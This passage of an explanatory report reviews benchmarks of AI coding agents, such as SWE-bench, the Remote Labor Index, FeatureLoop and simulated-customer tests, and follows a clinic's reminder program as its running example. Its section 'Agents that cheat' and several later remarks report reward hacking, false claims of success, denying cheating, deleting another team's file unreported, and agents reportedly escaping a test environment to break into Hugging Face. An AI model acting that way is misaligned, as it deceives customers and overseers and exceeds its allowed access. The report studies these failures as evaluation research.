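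The tests for unrequested behaviour also show that task descriptions can be incomplete even after expert review. Three experts independently reviewed each of the 500 tasks before OpenAI published them, partly to remove those with incomplete descriptions. A real customer would tell the implementer in a second round that two related cases still didn't work, but the benchmark has no second round, so it records a failure.

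OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, on which it found less contamination. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% on it and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 58.6%, according to LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*. Both companies have released newer models since, but Anthropic seems to have kept its lead in software. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra came first on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities but behind Claude Fable 5.1 on its software index. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested current models on 206 professional tasks and found that GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was "bad at software engineering". A customer who chooses a model for programming by its general ranking could therefore pick the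 wrong one.

### From repairs to paid projects

Repairing a mature project is quite different from building something for a clinic. The project already has a design, tests and programmers who maintain it, and somebody has noticed the fault and written it up.

OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark, from February 2025, moved closer to commercial work. It used 1,488 tasks from the freelance site Upwork, for which a company had paid freelancers a total of $1 million. In some tasks the model wrote code, and in others it chose the best of several freelancers' proposals. Engineers wrote tests that operated the finished application much as a user would, so function names no longer mattered. The best model at the time solved about a quarter of the coding tasks in the public part of the benchmark. That result is nearly two years old, so it is weak evidence about current models. Researchers have since moved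 on to longer coding tasks, such as those in MirrorCode, which, according to Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Epoch developed with the research group METR.

These benchmarks all use automatic tests, but the Remote Labor Index, developed by the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, uses people to judge whether a client would accept the work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) introduced it to measure how much real, paid work agents can do from start to finish. According to The Decoder, its 240 projects come from 358 freelancers and are worth a total of $144,000, an average of $600 each. Professionals needed an average of 28.9 hours per project, with a median of 11.5, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

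For each project, the agent receives the client's brief and input files. Human evaluators then compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and ask whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

The first results, from October 2025, were very low. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* lists 2.5% for the agent Manus, 2.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.7% for GPT-5. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the July 2026 results as 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best result rose from 6 acceptable projects out of 240 to 38 in less than a year. The three models in the July results now have successors, so today's best rate is probably higher.

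Some of the improvement came from how the Center ran the agents. It gave them up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client might. The first agent revised its work until the critic was satisfied or the money ran out. This resembles the clinic's rounds of feedback, except that the critic had only the brief. It could point out that a drawing lacked dimensions, but it couldn't supply information missing from the brief, such as the clinic manager's point that people will try to reply to a text.

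Replacement also depends on whether customers will accept the cost. The Center capped spending at $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. If all 240 Fable 5 attempts had reached the cap, they would have cost $36,000 and produced 38 acceptable projects, at about $950 each, which is more than the average freelancer's fee. Actual spending was probably lower, because the Center set the cap so that few projects would reach it. But someone would also have had to inspect all 240 deliverables to find the 38 acceptable ones.

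Software is only part of the index, whose 23 fields include web applications and data analysis, but also architecture, animation, audio and the design of physical objects. The Center's examples of failure are a ring with crudely modelled prongs, an advertisement for a tree-care company and a redesigned bathroom. It also observes that current models finish in minutes some coding that would take a person hours, but still can't transcribe music. The success rate for software alone could therefore well be much higher than the 15.8% across all fields. Projects in the index that take people longer didn't tend to be harder for agents, which is a problem for forecasts based on the length of tasks.

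### An employer's standard

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded each output against a list of things it would expect from an employee. The score is the share of the list that the output satisfied, and 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

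Epoch would have rejected every one of these outputs or sent it back for revision, so the 65% score doesn't mean the models could do 65% of the work. The reminder program that told a family about a counselling session also met most of the clinic's requirements. Hong and colleagues add that the models may have earned their points on the easier items.

In November, Epoch tested six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard, not even the two that top Epoch's index of benchmark results. So a model can lead on ordinary benchmarks and still fall short of what one employer expects.

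The October models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that needed judgement. One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes would be particularly dangerous in software for a customer. It ran an experiment on other models but allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A reminder program with a similar fault might fail to send a fifth of its texts and report that a fifth of patients ignore reminders, and the manager might well believe it.

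Eleven tasks from one research group are a small sample, and few of them resemble building software for a clinic. Epoch's staff were also judging possible replacements for themselves. But Epoch did remove a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that task.

### Agents that cheat

In the Remote Labor Index's bathroom project, the client wanted a 3D model and realistic pictures made from it. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model was malformed. A human evaluator could see this by opening the model. The Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge, after adjusting it so that its overall pass rate for older models matched that of the human evaluators. For the newer models, the judge's pass rate was much too high. It passed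 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators passed 8.33%.

A customer who can't read code sees only the results of an agent's work. In the clinic's fifth round, the programmer wrote an automatic test in which a made-up patient books at short notice and should get a text. An agent could fix the fault properly or just add a line that sends a text whenever that made-up patient appears. The test would pass either way, but with the added line, real patients would still get no text. A programmer reading the change would notice the made-up patient's name in it, while the manager would see only a message that all tests had passed.

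Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent satisfies whatever measures success without doing the job. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios that the company keeps private. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

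| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash appear in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. The article also describes how, in July, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

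Even the low rates add up over a long conversation. If every request carried the same risk as Gray Swan's scenarios, the chance of at least one cheat in ten rounds would be about 8% with GPT-6.2 Astra (1 − 0.992¹⁰), 34% with Claude Fable 5.2 and 57% with Gemini 4 Neon. Many requests probably offer less opportunity to cheat, and some cheats would do little harm. However, in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) relays the concern that cheating on small matters is a warning about how a model will behave on serious ones.

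How customers decide whether to accept work may also affect how often models cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any other agent's work. Customers who can't read code follow much the same rule, because they accept software that appears to work. After seeing a teammate's cheat succeed, agents cheated 94% of the time. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw, 34% still cheated. These results matter when a team of agents builds software without a programmer.

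The customer can't rely on asking the model either. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reports on a study by the UK's AI Security Institute in which all five models cheated on cybersecurity tasks and most would not admit it when asked. Models also give false assurances without cheating. Zapier, which sells automation software, describes an analysis of older models in its *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*. The agent reported success in 72% to 91% of the tasks it failed, depending on the model.

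Human programmers can also cut corners and lie about it, and customers who can't read code have always had to trust them. Gray Swan's table doesn't include human freelancers, so it can't show whether the best models are less honest than the people they would replace. The table does show that the choice of model matters a great deal, but a clinic's manager is unlikely to have looked up the rates.

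### What happens before and after the test

If somebody wrote down everything the clinic had settled by the end of the fifth round, from the 48-hour reminder to the wording of the text, a good current agent could very probably build the program. It is smaller than many jobs that agents already complete. For small, clearly described software, writing the code is no longer much of a reason to employ a programmer. There is less evidence about large systems, and even less about faults that neither a test nor a human evaluator would notice.

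In these tests, somebody has written a description of the whole job before the agent begins, which nobody had done for the clinic's program. The description is either a user's report of a fault they found in an open-source project or a client's brief that a stranger can follow. An agent could therefore score 100% without asking a useful question or noticing that two people wanted incompatible things.

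SWE-bench-style tests also stop after one change, and the next task starts from code that human programmers wrote and maintained, so these tests can't detect the gradual decay that Naur described. The regression tests in SWE-bench check that a change leaves older features working, but programmers wrote them. At the clinic, the agent would have to write such tests itself and update them as the rules changed.

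A single attempt can also make a model look worse than it would be with a real customer. The client who ordered the ring could have complained about the prongs, and the agent might have fixed them in an hour. The index counts that project as a failure, the same as one the agent could never have finished. With feedback, some of the 202 projects that Fable 5 failed might have become acceptable. The number would depend on how well the agent could fix what a client complained about without spoiling the parts that were already right.

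## Tests in which requirements arrive in stages

Several research groups have built tests that continue after the agent's first delivery. The agent changes the code to meet one request, then gets another and must build on its own earlier work. Hidden tests check the result after each stage. The process is much like the clinic's five rounds, except that the requests come from a script instead of a customer. Researchers can repeat it hundreds of times under the same conditions.

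### One project requested in three ways

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced FeatureLoop, a benchmark from the Chinese technology company Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong. It has 61 tasks from 34 public software projects. Each task is to develop one feature over two to eight stages, starting from requests that people posted publicly. Some later messages add or clarify a requirement, as the clinic's owner did with the cancellation fee. Others give corrective feedback, like the manager's report that patients who booked at short notice were getting no texts.

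One task involves Excalidraw, a browser-based drawing tool. The user first asks for a "Grow" menu on a selected shape. At stage two, the menu must create a new shape joined to the old one by an arrow. At stage three, the arrow must bend and follow when somebody drags either shape. Stage four lets the user convert a shape to another type without losing its text, style or arrows. Stage five adds blur effects, and stage six lets a shape act as a mask for whatever lies above it. An arrow that stays behind when its shape moves becomes a fault only at stage three, because the user hasn't asked for arrows to follow shapes before then. The agent may get a report about the fault at that stage.

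Success is cumulative. Let W be the code as it stands. Each requirement has a value Z(W), which is 1 if the code passes that requirement's tests and 0 if it doesn't. Let b(W) be 1 if everything that worked before the task still works. If the user has stated n requirements by stage i, the stage succeeds when

Cᵢ(W) = b(W) × Z₁(W) × Z₂(W) × … × Zₙ(W) = 1.

A single zero makes the product zero, so a program that handles masking perfectly at stage six still gets zero if its arrows no longer follow their shapes. The clinic's program would have failed in the same way after the fourth round, when the 48-hour reminders worked but patients who booked at short notice got no reminder.

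Twelve models, none from Anthropic or Google, attempted every task in three ways. In the first, the agent got all the requirements at once and had one session to build the feature. In the second, it got the requirements one stage at a time and was not told about failures. In the third, the requirements again came in stages, but the agent got up to two reports per stage, each describing at most two visible problems, before the next request. Another language model wrote these reports from the failed tests without revealing the tests. The final requirements and tests were the same in all three.

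| Model | Completed, all upfront | Completed, staged | Completed, staged with correction | Failed stages repaired | Working requirements later broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 68.9% | 72.1% | 12.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.5% | 62.3% | 70.5% | 8.5% | 14.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3% | 54.1% | 70.5% | 16.1% | 5.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 27.9% | 37.7% | 63.9% | 24.7% | 28.3% |
| Hy3 | 21.3% | 32.8% | 36.1% | 13.0% | 18.2% |
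| All 12 models | 40.3% | 51.6% | 64.1% | 15.4% | 11.4% |

All 12 models tested completed more tasks when the requirements came in stages than when they were all given at the start. The models included GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI has since replaced with GPT-6.2 Astra. This is good evidence against the idea that a model needs the complete specification before it starts.

But agents working in stages also had a separate turn for each request, while those given everything upfront had only one session. The average run used 6.9 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) with everything upfront, 12.1 million with stages and 17.8 million with correction. GPT-6 Astra's use rose from 1.6 million to 8.2 million with stages alone. Feng and colleagues did not test an agent that got the whole specification and then several prompts to check its work, so some of the improvement may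 come from the extra work. The customer would benefit either way, but the additional tokens cost money.

A completion rate doesn't show how much trouble the customer had along the way, so Feng and colleagues also calculated a score that gives less credit for late success. The opening stage scores 1 if it works at the first attempt. A later stage scores 1 if it already works before the customer asks for it, and 0.5 if it works straight after the request. Each corrective report multiplies the credit by 0.4, so a later stage that takes one report scores 0.2. A stage that still fails after two reports scores 0, even if the agent fixes it later. A task's score is the geometric mean of its stage scores, or zero if the final software fails. For example, stage scores of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 give (1 × 0.5 × 0.5)^(1/3), or about 0.63. If the second stage takes one report, the task's score drops to about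 0.46.

GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 46.5%, but the scoring method makes that look worse than it is. The score halves the credit for any requirement the customer had to state, even though 85 of the 147 later requirements depended on a new direction or on information that nobody had yet given the agent. As a result, an agent that carried out every request perfectly the first time would usually score only about 71% (√0.5) on a two-stage task, and more than half of the tasks have two stages. The number of corrective reports is easier to interpret. GPT-6 Astra got an average of 2.0 per task, and Hy3, an older Tencent model, got 4.0.

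### Reporting a fault rarely fixes it

When a stage failed at the first attempt and the agent got a report, it had everything working within two reports in only 113 of 733 cases (15.4%). The first report led to 95 of these repairs and the second to 18, so a second report helped little. The earlier calculation for the clinic, in which a customer who noticed nine in ten mistakes had a 93% chance of faultless software, assumed that the model repairs every mistake the customer notices, which was much too optimistic for these tasks.

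The 15.4% repair rate is low partly because of how the benchmark counts failures. A stage fails if anything the user has asked for so far doesn't work, so one unrepaired fault can make every later stage of the same task fail. Nine tasks in the TypeScript programming language account for 354 of the 733 failures, and agents repaired only 14 of those. In the rest of the benchmark they repaired 99 of 379, or about 26%. That is better, but customers would still be frustrated if three in four of their complaints didn't lead to a fix.

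Correction nevertheless raised the completion rate by 12 points. In 119 cases, a model failed a task with staged requests alone but completed it in a separate run where correction was available. In 57 of these, the model received no corrective report during the successful run, so it had simply done better on another attempt. A customer whose complaints aren't improving the software might do well to start over with a new run.

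Of the requirements that had worked and were retested at a later stage, 11.4% later failed. GPT-6 Astra kept all 57 of its requirements working, while Grok 4.6 broke 13 of 46. In a task on the chat program NextChat, Grok repaired the first stage after a report, then introduced an error during the second stage that stopped the program from working. It added features for four more stages without fixing the error, and at the end one of the six requirements worked.

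Feng and colleagues reviewed all 263 failed runs in which correction was available. In 75.3% of them, the agent had either skipped a relevant check of what the user would do or checked something else in its place. One agent tested an internal component for merging data and found that it worked, but the live service kept its old behaviour. At the clinic, this would be like testing that the program writes the right reminder without checking that a phone receives it.

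Success also varied a lot with the kind of software. With correction, models completed 84.0% of tasks on services (programs that run in the background and answer requests) but only 31.0% of tasks on browser applications. The 31.0% is a rough figure because there were only seven browser tasks. The clinic's reminder program is closer to a service, but many customers want software with screens.

### Starting from the agent's own code

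An agent may fail in a late round because the request is hard or because of the code it wrote in earlier rounds. *EVOCODE-BENCH* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes using 26 tasks, with 227 rounds in total, and 13 agents. Every task includes at least one correction to earlier behaviour and one request that conflicts with it. In one 15-round task, the agent builds a tool for processing data files. Round five replaces the method for detecting altered files, and round ten changes how the tool records the result. The tests for round 15 still check every earlier requirement that remains valid.

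For the cumulative score, the agent works through a task's rounds, building on its own code. The run ends at the first failure, and all later rounds count as failures. Each agent has four attempts, and a round counts as a success if any attempt passes it. For the single-round score, the agent does only one round, starting from a correct reference solution to all the earlier ones.

Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest cumulative score, 54.0%, and scored 76.7% on single rounds. GPT-5.5 scored 52.4% cumulatively and 74.4% on single rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest single-round score, 78.9%, but a cumulative score of only 44.0%. For 12 of the 13 agents, the cumulative score was 22 to 40 percentage points below the single-round score. Newer models have replaced the three named here, so these scores are out of date, but the gap may well persist.

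The average cumulative pass rate fell from 46.7% in round one to 21.3% in round five, while the single-round rate stayed between 52% and 57% from round three to round eight. The later requests were therefore not much harder in themselves. When agents started from correct code, they could complete 57% of the rounds they failed on the cumulative test. Some of the gap comes from the scoring, because after one failure every later round also counts as failed, including those the agent never tried. But allowing four attempts has the opposite effect. In round one, all four attempts succeeded in 67% of the cases where at least one did, but this fell to 20% by round five, so a customer with one project can't count on getting the best attempt.

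These results are consistent with FeatureLoop, where dividing the work into stages helped, because the two benchmarks compare different things. FeatureLoop compares giving an agent all the requirements together with giving them in stages, and the agent always builds on its own code. In EvoCode-Bench, the requirements always arrive in rounds, and the comparison is between starting from the agent's own code and starting from a correct solution. An agent can do better with stages than with a single large request and still suffer from its earlier mistakes.

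Shen and colleagues cite work by Laban and colleagues showing that spreading information over several turns of a conversation can sharply reduce a model's performance. This is harder to reconcile with FeatureLoop, where splitting up the requirements didn't hurt performance. The difference may be that each stage in FeatureLoop is something the agent can build and run.

The single-round score also gives a rough idea of how much a programmer could help by cleaning up the code after each round. Starting from correct code raised the two best agents' scores by about 22 points. A real programmer would probably add less, since programmers make mistakes and the reference solution passes every test. But a customer who can't read code would find it very hard to do this cleanup.

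Agents found changed requirements harder than added ones. Among early rounds, they passed 43.2% of those that only added something, 31.9% of those that corrected earlier behaviour, and 25.0% of those that overturned an earlier assumption. The clinic's move from 24 to 48 hours was a change of this harder kind. Agents' average cumulative score was 50.1% on the four tasks that kept the current requirements in a file inside the project, and about 21% on the others. Four tasks are too few to show that the file helps, but a model could easily keep one for a customer, and anyone could read it without knowing how to program.

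### How failures compound

Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting each round right. If the rounds are independent, its chance of getting five right in a row is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If the customer reports every failure and the agent repairs 15.4% of them, its chance of success per round rises to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.154 = 0.9154, and its chance of getting all five right rises to 0.9154⁵, or about 64%. If the agent repaired half of its failures, the chance of getting all five right would be 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

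Independence means that a failure in one round doesn't change the odds in the next. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same Tencent team, tested whether this holds. The researchers took 73 features from the histories of public projects and had 10 agents rebuild each one over 2 to 10 stages, without telling them about any failures. Agents passed the tests for a stage's new behaviour 70.2% of the time if they had passed the previous stage, but only 22.6% of the time if they had failed it. The gap appeared for every agent, so weak agents can't fully explain it. Hard tasks can't fully explain it either, because the gap remained when the researchers compared agents on the same stage of the same task (72.6% against 29.0%).

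Faults from earlier stages contributed to 72.9% of failures in later ones. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed anything wrong. It did notice in 50 stages, and repaired the fault in 34 of them. This repair rate is much higher than in FeatureLoop, where somebody told the agent about the fault. The rate may be higher because agents mostly notice faults that are easy to fix.

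Suppose the chance of success is 90% after a success but only 30% after a failure. The chance of five successes in a row is still 59%, because such a run contains no failures. But projects that go wrong now tend to stay wrong, so by the fifth round only about 77% of new requests would work, instead of 90%. A customer who catches the first fault and gets it repaired therefore gains more than the simple calculation suggests, because the repair also makes later rounds more likely to succeed.

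In Wang and colleagues' test, the agents passed the first stage in 62.7% of runs but had the whole feature working at the end in only 28.5%. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 83.6% of first stages and completed 49.3% of the features. Agents that had passed every earlier stage passed the next one 70.1% of the time. If those rates held for all features, agents would complete 44% of features with two stages (0.627 × 0.701) and 15% of those with five (0.627 × 0.701⁴). They completed 44.4% of the two-stage features but only 1.5%, or two runs, of those with five or more stages. The long features were probably harder from the start, because agents that had passed every earlier stage did no worse at later stages than at the second.

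Regressions were rarer than inherited faults. Of the runs in which the finished feature worked, only 3.3% broke something else in the project. This is lower than FeatureLoop's 11.4% partly because it leaves out runs in which the feature itself failed. Still, it suggests that building on code that was already faulty is a bigger problem for agents than breaking working code.

The results of the agents' own tests barely predicted whether their code would pass the hidden tests for the new behaviour. Agents finished 73.8% of stages with their own tests passing, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests, against 50.4% of all stages. So the clinic's manager would learn very little from a report that all tests had passed. When an agent's last test failed, the agent usually called the failure unrelated to its changes or older than them. This happened in 321 of 367 such stages, but the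 agent had checked the claim against the earlier code in only 23.

### What repeated changes do to the code

Naur expected software to decay when people who lack the original theory keep extending it. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 36 problems with 196 stages in total. At each stage, the agent saw only the new request and its own earlier code, not the conversation that had produced it, much like the later programmers in Naur's example. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files. The next request adds JavaScript and C++, and the last adds three more languages. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into every part of the first version has to undo them later.

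Orlanski and colleagues measured what they call erosion, the concentration of a program's complexity in a few overloaded functions. They gave each function a mass equal to its complexity (roughly the number of separate paths through it) times the square root of its length in lines. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and ten functions with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 20 × √100, or 200. Each small one has a mass of 4 × √25, or 20, so the ten together also have a mass of 200. The program's erosion is therefore 50%.

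Erosion increased in 77% of the agents' runs. In one of those runs, the main function in Claude Opus 4.7's program grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The function handled seven options with almost identical blocks of code, which the model never combined. Erosion averaged 68% in the agents' programs and 34% in 473 public Python projects. It increased in 53% of those projects over their recorded histories.

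The public projects are a weak baseline because their programmers were not solving the same problems. Many of the projects are also mature, and their maintainers had time to tidy the code. Orlanski and colleagues calculate that erosion grew five times as fast in the agents' code, but they compare each stage of an agent's work, which adds a whole set of features, with a sampled change to a public project, which may be a small repair. Some of the difference therefore comes from the size of the steps.

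The results confirm that the code gets messier, but they don't show that a customer would notice within the first few rounds. Erosion had almost no correlation with success at the next stage (−0.02) and only a weak one with that stage's cost (0.17). The cost per stage more than doubled from the first stage to the last, but the programs were growing too, and length predicted cost much better than erosion did (0.50). These problems have at most eight stages, whereas the compiler in Naur's example decayed over about ten years.

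Telling the agents to write cleaner code made the code less messy but did not make the software work better. GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 49% to 21%, but the share of stages in which it passed every test, including those from earlier stages, also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. The 14.8% was the best result of any model, and no model completed a whole problem. GPT-5.5 got the core features working in 66.8% of stages, so many of its failures were in error handling, less obvious cases or older requirements.

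### What a fixed script leaves out

No human programmers attempted any of these tasks under the same conditions, so it is impossible to say whether a freelancer would complete more than 64.1% of FeatureLoop's tasks. The tasks in Wang and colleagues' test come from project histories, so developers did eventually build those features. But they could run the project's tests and hear from its users, and a history of finished changes may not show how many mistakes they made first. A freelancer who had to pass hidden tests without being told of any failures might also do badly.

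The tests are stricter than most customers in some ways. Many tasks involve libraries and command-line tools, whose users are programmers and depend on exact names and formats. The instructions in Wang and colleagues' test even include the wording of error messages, which the clinic's manager would neither specify nor care about. A program can fail a whole task because of one wrong detail. But the tests can't detect a confusing screen, or a security hole that nobody thought to test for.

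The researchers also decided what the customer would want before the agent wrote any code. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark for web applications, bases its follow-up requests on features of real products. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) puts 542 programming tasks through the same eight steps to keep the comparison controlled, even though some steps will be unnatural for some tasks. FeatureLoop adapts slightly by skipping requests that the agent has already satisfied, but it only adds requirements and never withdraws any.

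At the clinic, the manager asked for patients to be able to cancel appointments by replying because the sample text invited a reply. A different draft might have led to a different request, and a good one might have prevented some complaints. The programmer also pointed out, before writing any code, that the owner's late fee would apply to every patient who cancelled by text. A test with a fixed script gives no credit for that objection. An agent would pass by coding the fee exactly as requested, and nobody would answer if it stopped to ask about the fee.

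## Tests with simulated customers who leave things unsaid

A script can't answer when an agent asks about the cancellation fee, so some researchers have another language model play the customer instead. They tell it things the coding agent doesn't know and let the two talk. These tests can show whether the agent finds out what the customer hasn't said and how much correction it needs.

### How to build a simulated customer

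Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, a company that makes data and tests for AI models, published the full instructions for their simulated customer in *SWE-INTERACT*. The customer's hidden goal is the complete written description of a programming task. If the agent asks about something the description doesn't cover, the customer must not make up an answer and should say something like "your call". The customer plays a busy colleague who writes short, casual messages. Raghavendra and colleagues based this persona on the most common type of user in SWE-chat, a collection of recorded sessions between people and coding agents.

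The rules also have the customer open with a vague request and approve almost any reasonable plan. When the agent shows work, the customer compares it with the hidden goal and raises one problem at a time. The customer can search the agent's files to find problems, but the agent can reach the customer only through messages. In one of the longest sessions, the customer sent 27 messages and ran 332 commands to inspect the work.

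A simulated clinic manager would start by saying that patients keep forgetting their appointments. Its hidden goal would include the rule that reminders must not reveal the reason for a visit, and it would mention this rule after finding a draft that broke it. The real manager did much the same, but had no list of requirements to consult. A simulated customer knows every requirement from the start and withholds some, whereas a real one may discover a requirement partway through the project.

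### Whether models ask

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. A language model shortened each task's description, mostly by removing details such as error messages and pieces of code. Agents then worked in three settings: with the full description, with the short one and nobody to ask, and with the short one and a simulated user who had the full description and answered only from it.

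All six models solved more of the vaguely described tasks when they could ask questions, with gains of up to 74%, but none did as well as with the full description. Claude Sonnet 4 came closest, reaching 89% of its success rate with the full description. Llama 3.1 reached only 54% of its own rate.

However, the researchers had ordered the agents to ask, and without such an order they almost never did. In another experiment, each agent got either a full or a short description at random and had to decide for itself whether to ask questions. When merely allowed to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to do so for 44% of the short descriptions. When told that questions were critical to success, it failed to ask for only 18% of them, and it asked unnecessarily for only 3% of the full ones. Qwen 3 Coder, which was about as good at these programming tasks, never asked under any of the instructions.

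These models are old now, and some newer ones ask users questions much more often. But frequent questions are a poor guide to how well a model will do. *SWE-JOURNEY* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on long programming tasks with simulated users. Claude Opus 5 asked for information, a decision or approval in 55% of its replies and GPT-5.6 Sol in 19%, yet they passed almost the same share of the tests for requested features, 52.2% and 51.5%. Tencent's Hy3 asked in 54% of its replies and passed 38.7% of the tests.

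The content of the questions matters more than their number. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required models to ask questions, Qwen 3 Coder asked about six per task and Claude Sonnet 4 about four, but they got similar amounts of information. Claude Sonnet 4 looked through the code first and asked about what it couldn't find there, mainly how the software should behave and what was going wrong. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about implementation details that the user didn't know. The clinic's manager could say whether a cancelled appointment should become available immediately, but not which function should make it available.

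If asked, this simulated user would name the files the agent had to change, which a customer who can't program couldn't do. Claude Sonnet 4 didn't depend on this help, since it rarely asked for the file names and solved 61% of tasks without them. The older Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of tasks when it got the names and 38% when it didn't.

Two newer benchmarks have agents build whole programs from vague requests. In *ICAE-Bench* (2026), the agent gets a vague product document and can question a simulated user, who answers from a stored record of the missing requirements. Hidden tests then check what the program does. In *Asuka-Bench* (2026), agents build websites and get feedback based on what a visitor could observe in a browser, which is closer to what a customer who can't read code could give.

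Asuka-Bench tested eight models and found that vague requests made first drafts substantially worse, but that feedback largely closed the gap within three rounds. This is more encouraging than FeatureLoop, where reporting a fault rarely fixed it, perhaps because a new website is easier to change than a mature project. Asuka-Bench also found that a model's ability to repair a website had little to do with the quality of its first draft, so a customer who chooses a model by comparing first drafts could end up with one that is bad at using feedback. GPT-5.4 both played the user and operated the websites, so another model in that role might have given different scores, although the automatic judgments agreed with a human's about 93% of the time.

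### Failures after the customer has explained

The models that Laban and colleagues tested in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) are several generations old, but Raghavendra and colleagues found that coding agents from 2026 also do worse when a request arrives in pieces. They ran 75 difficult tasks from existing benchmarks both with complete instructions and with their simulated customer, and graded the final code with the same hidden tests and other checks in both cases.

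Claude Opus 4.8 completed 50.7% of the tasks when given complete instructions and 26.7% when working with the simulated customer. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 48.0% and 24.7%. Attempts with the customer also cost more, with the average for Opus 4.8 rising from $5.09 to $11.80.

The agents seldom failed because they never found out what the customer wanted. Another model compared their code with a list of the customer's goals, and judged that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had eventually addressed more than 90% of them on average. A model also labelled the causes of 287 failures. About a third of the labels were for technical mistakes in something the agent had understood, and another third for requirements that the customer had stated and the agent had forgotten. Only 14% were for misunderstandings or bad assumptions. Another 12% were for requirements that the simulated customer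 had never mentioned, which is a fault in the test.

The better agents also worked out much of what users left unsaid. In one task, a user of Open Library, an online book catalogue, wanted imported authors matched by their identifiers on other websites, so that the catalogue would stop creating duplicates. The user asked for an error "on conflicts" but didn't say what might conflict. GPT-5.5 read the code and planned for several cases, such as identifiers that pointed to two different authors. Its plan covered 96 of the 100 points on the list of goals. Given the same message, Gemini 3.5 Flash covered 19. The clinic's programmer used the same skill to spot the problem with the late fee.

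Another of the researchers' experiments suggests that customers' slowness to reveal their wishes explains only a small part of the drop from 50.7% to 26.7%. They replaced the busy colleague with a neutral customer who handed over the requirements much more readily. With the same model playing both customers, Opus 4.8 completed 22.7% of the tasks with the busy one and 29.3% with the neutral one, still far below 50.7%.

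The rest may come from details that get lost when one model describes a task to another. In a different Open Library task, the hidden tests called a function without a list of approved websites and passed only if it used a built-in list instead. The simulated customer never mentioned this, so the agent's version failed. A librarian who wanted the feature would have cared little about how programmers call the function. Chance could also account for a few points, since there were 75 tasks and only one run with complete instructions.

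### How many corrections an agent needs

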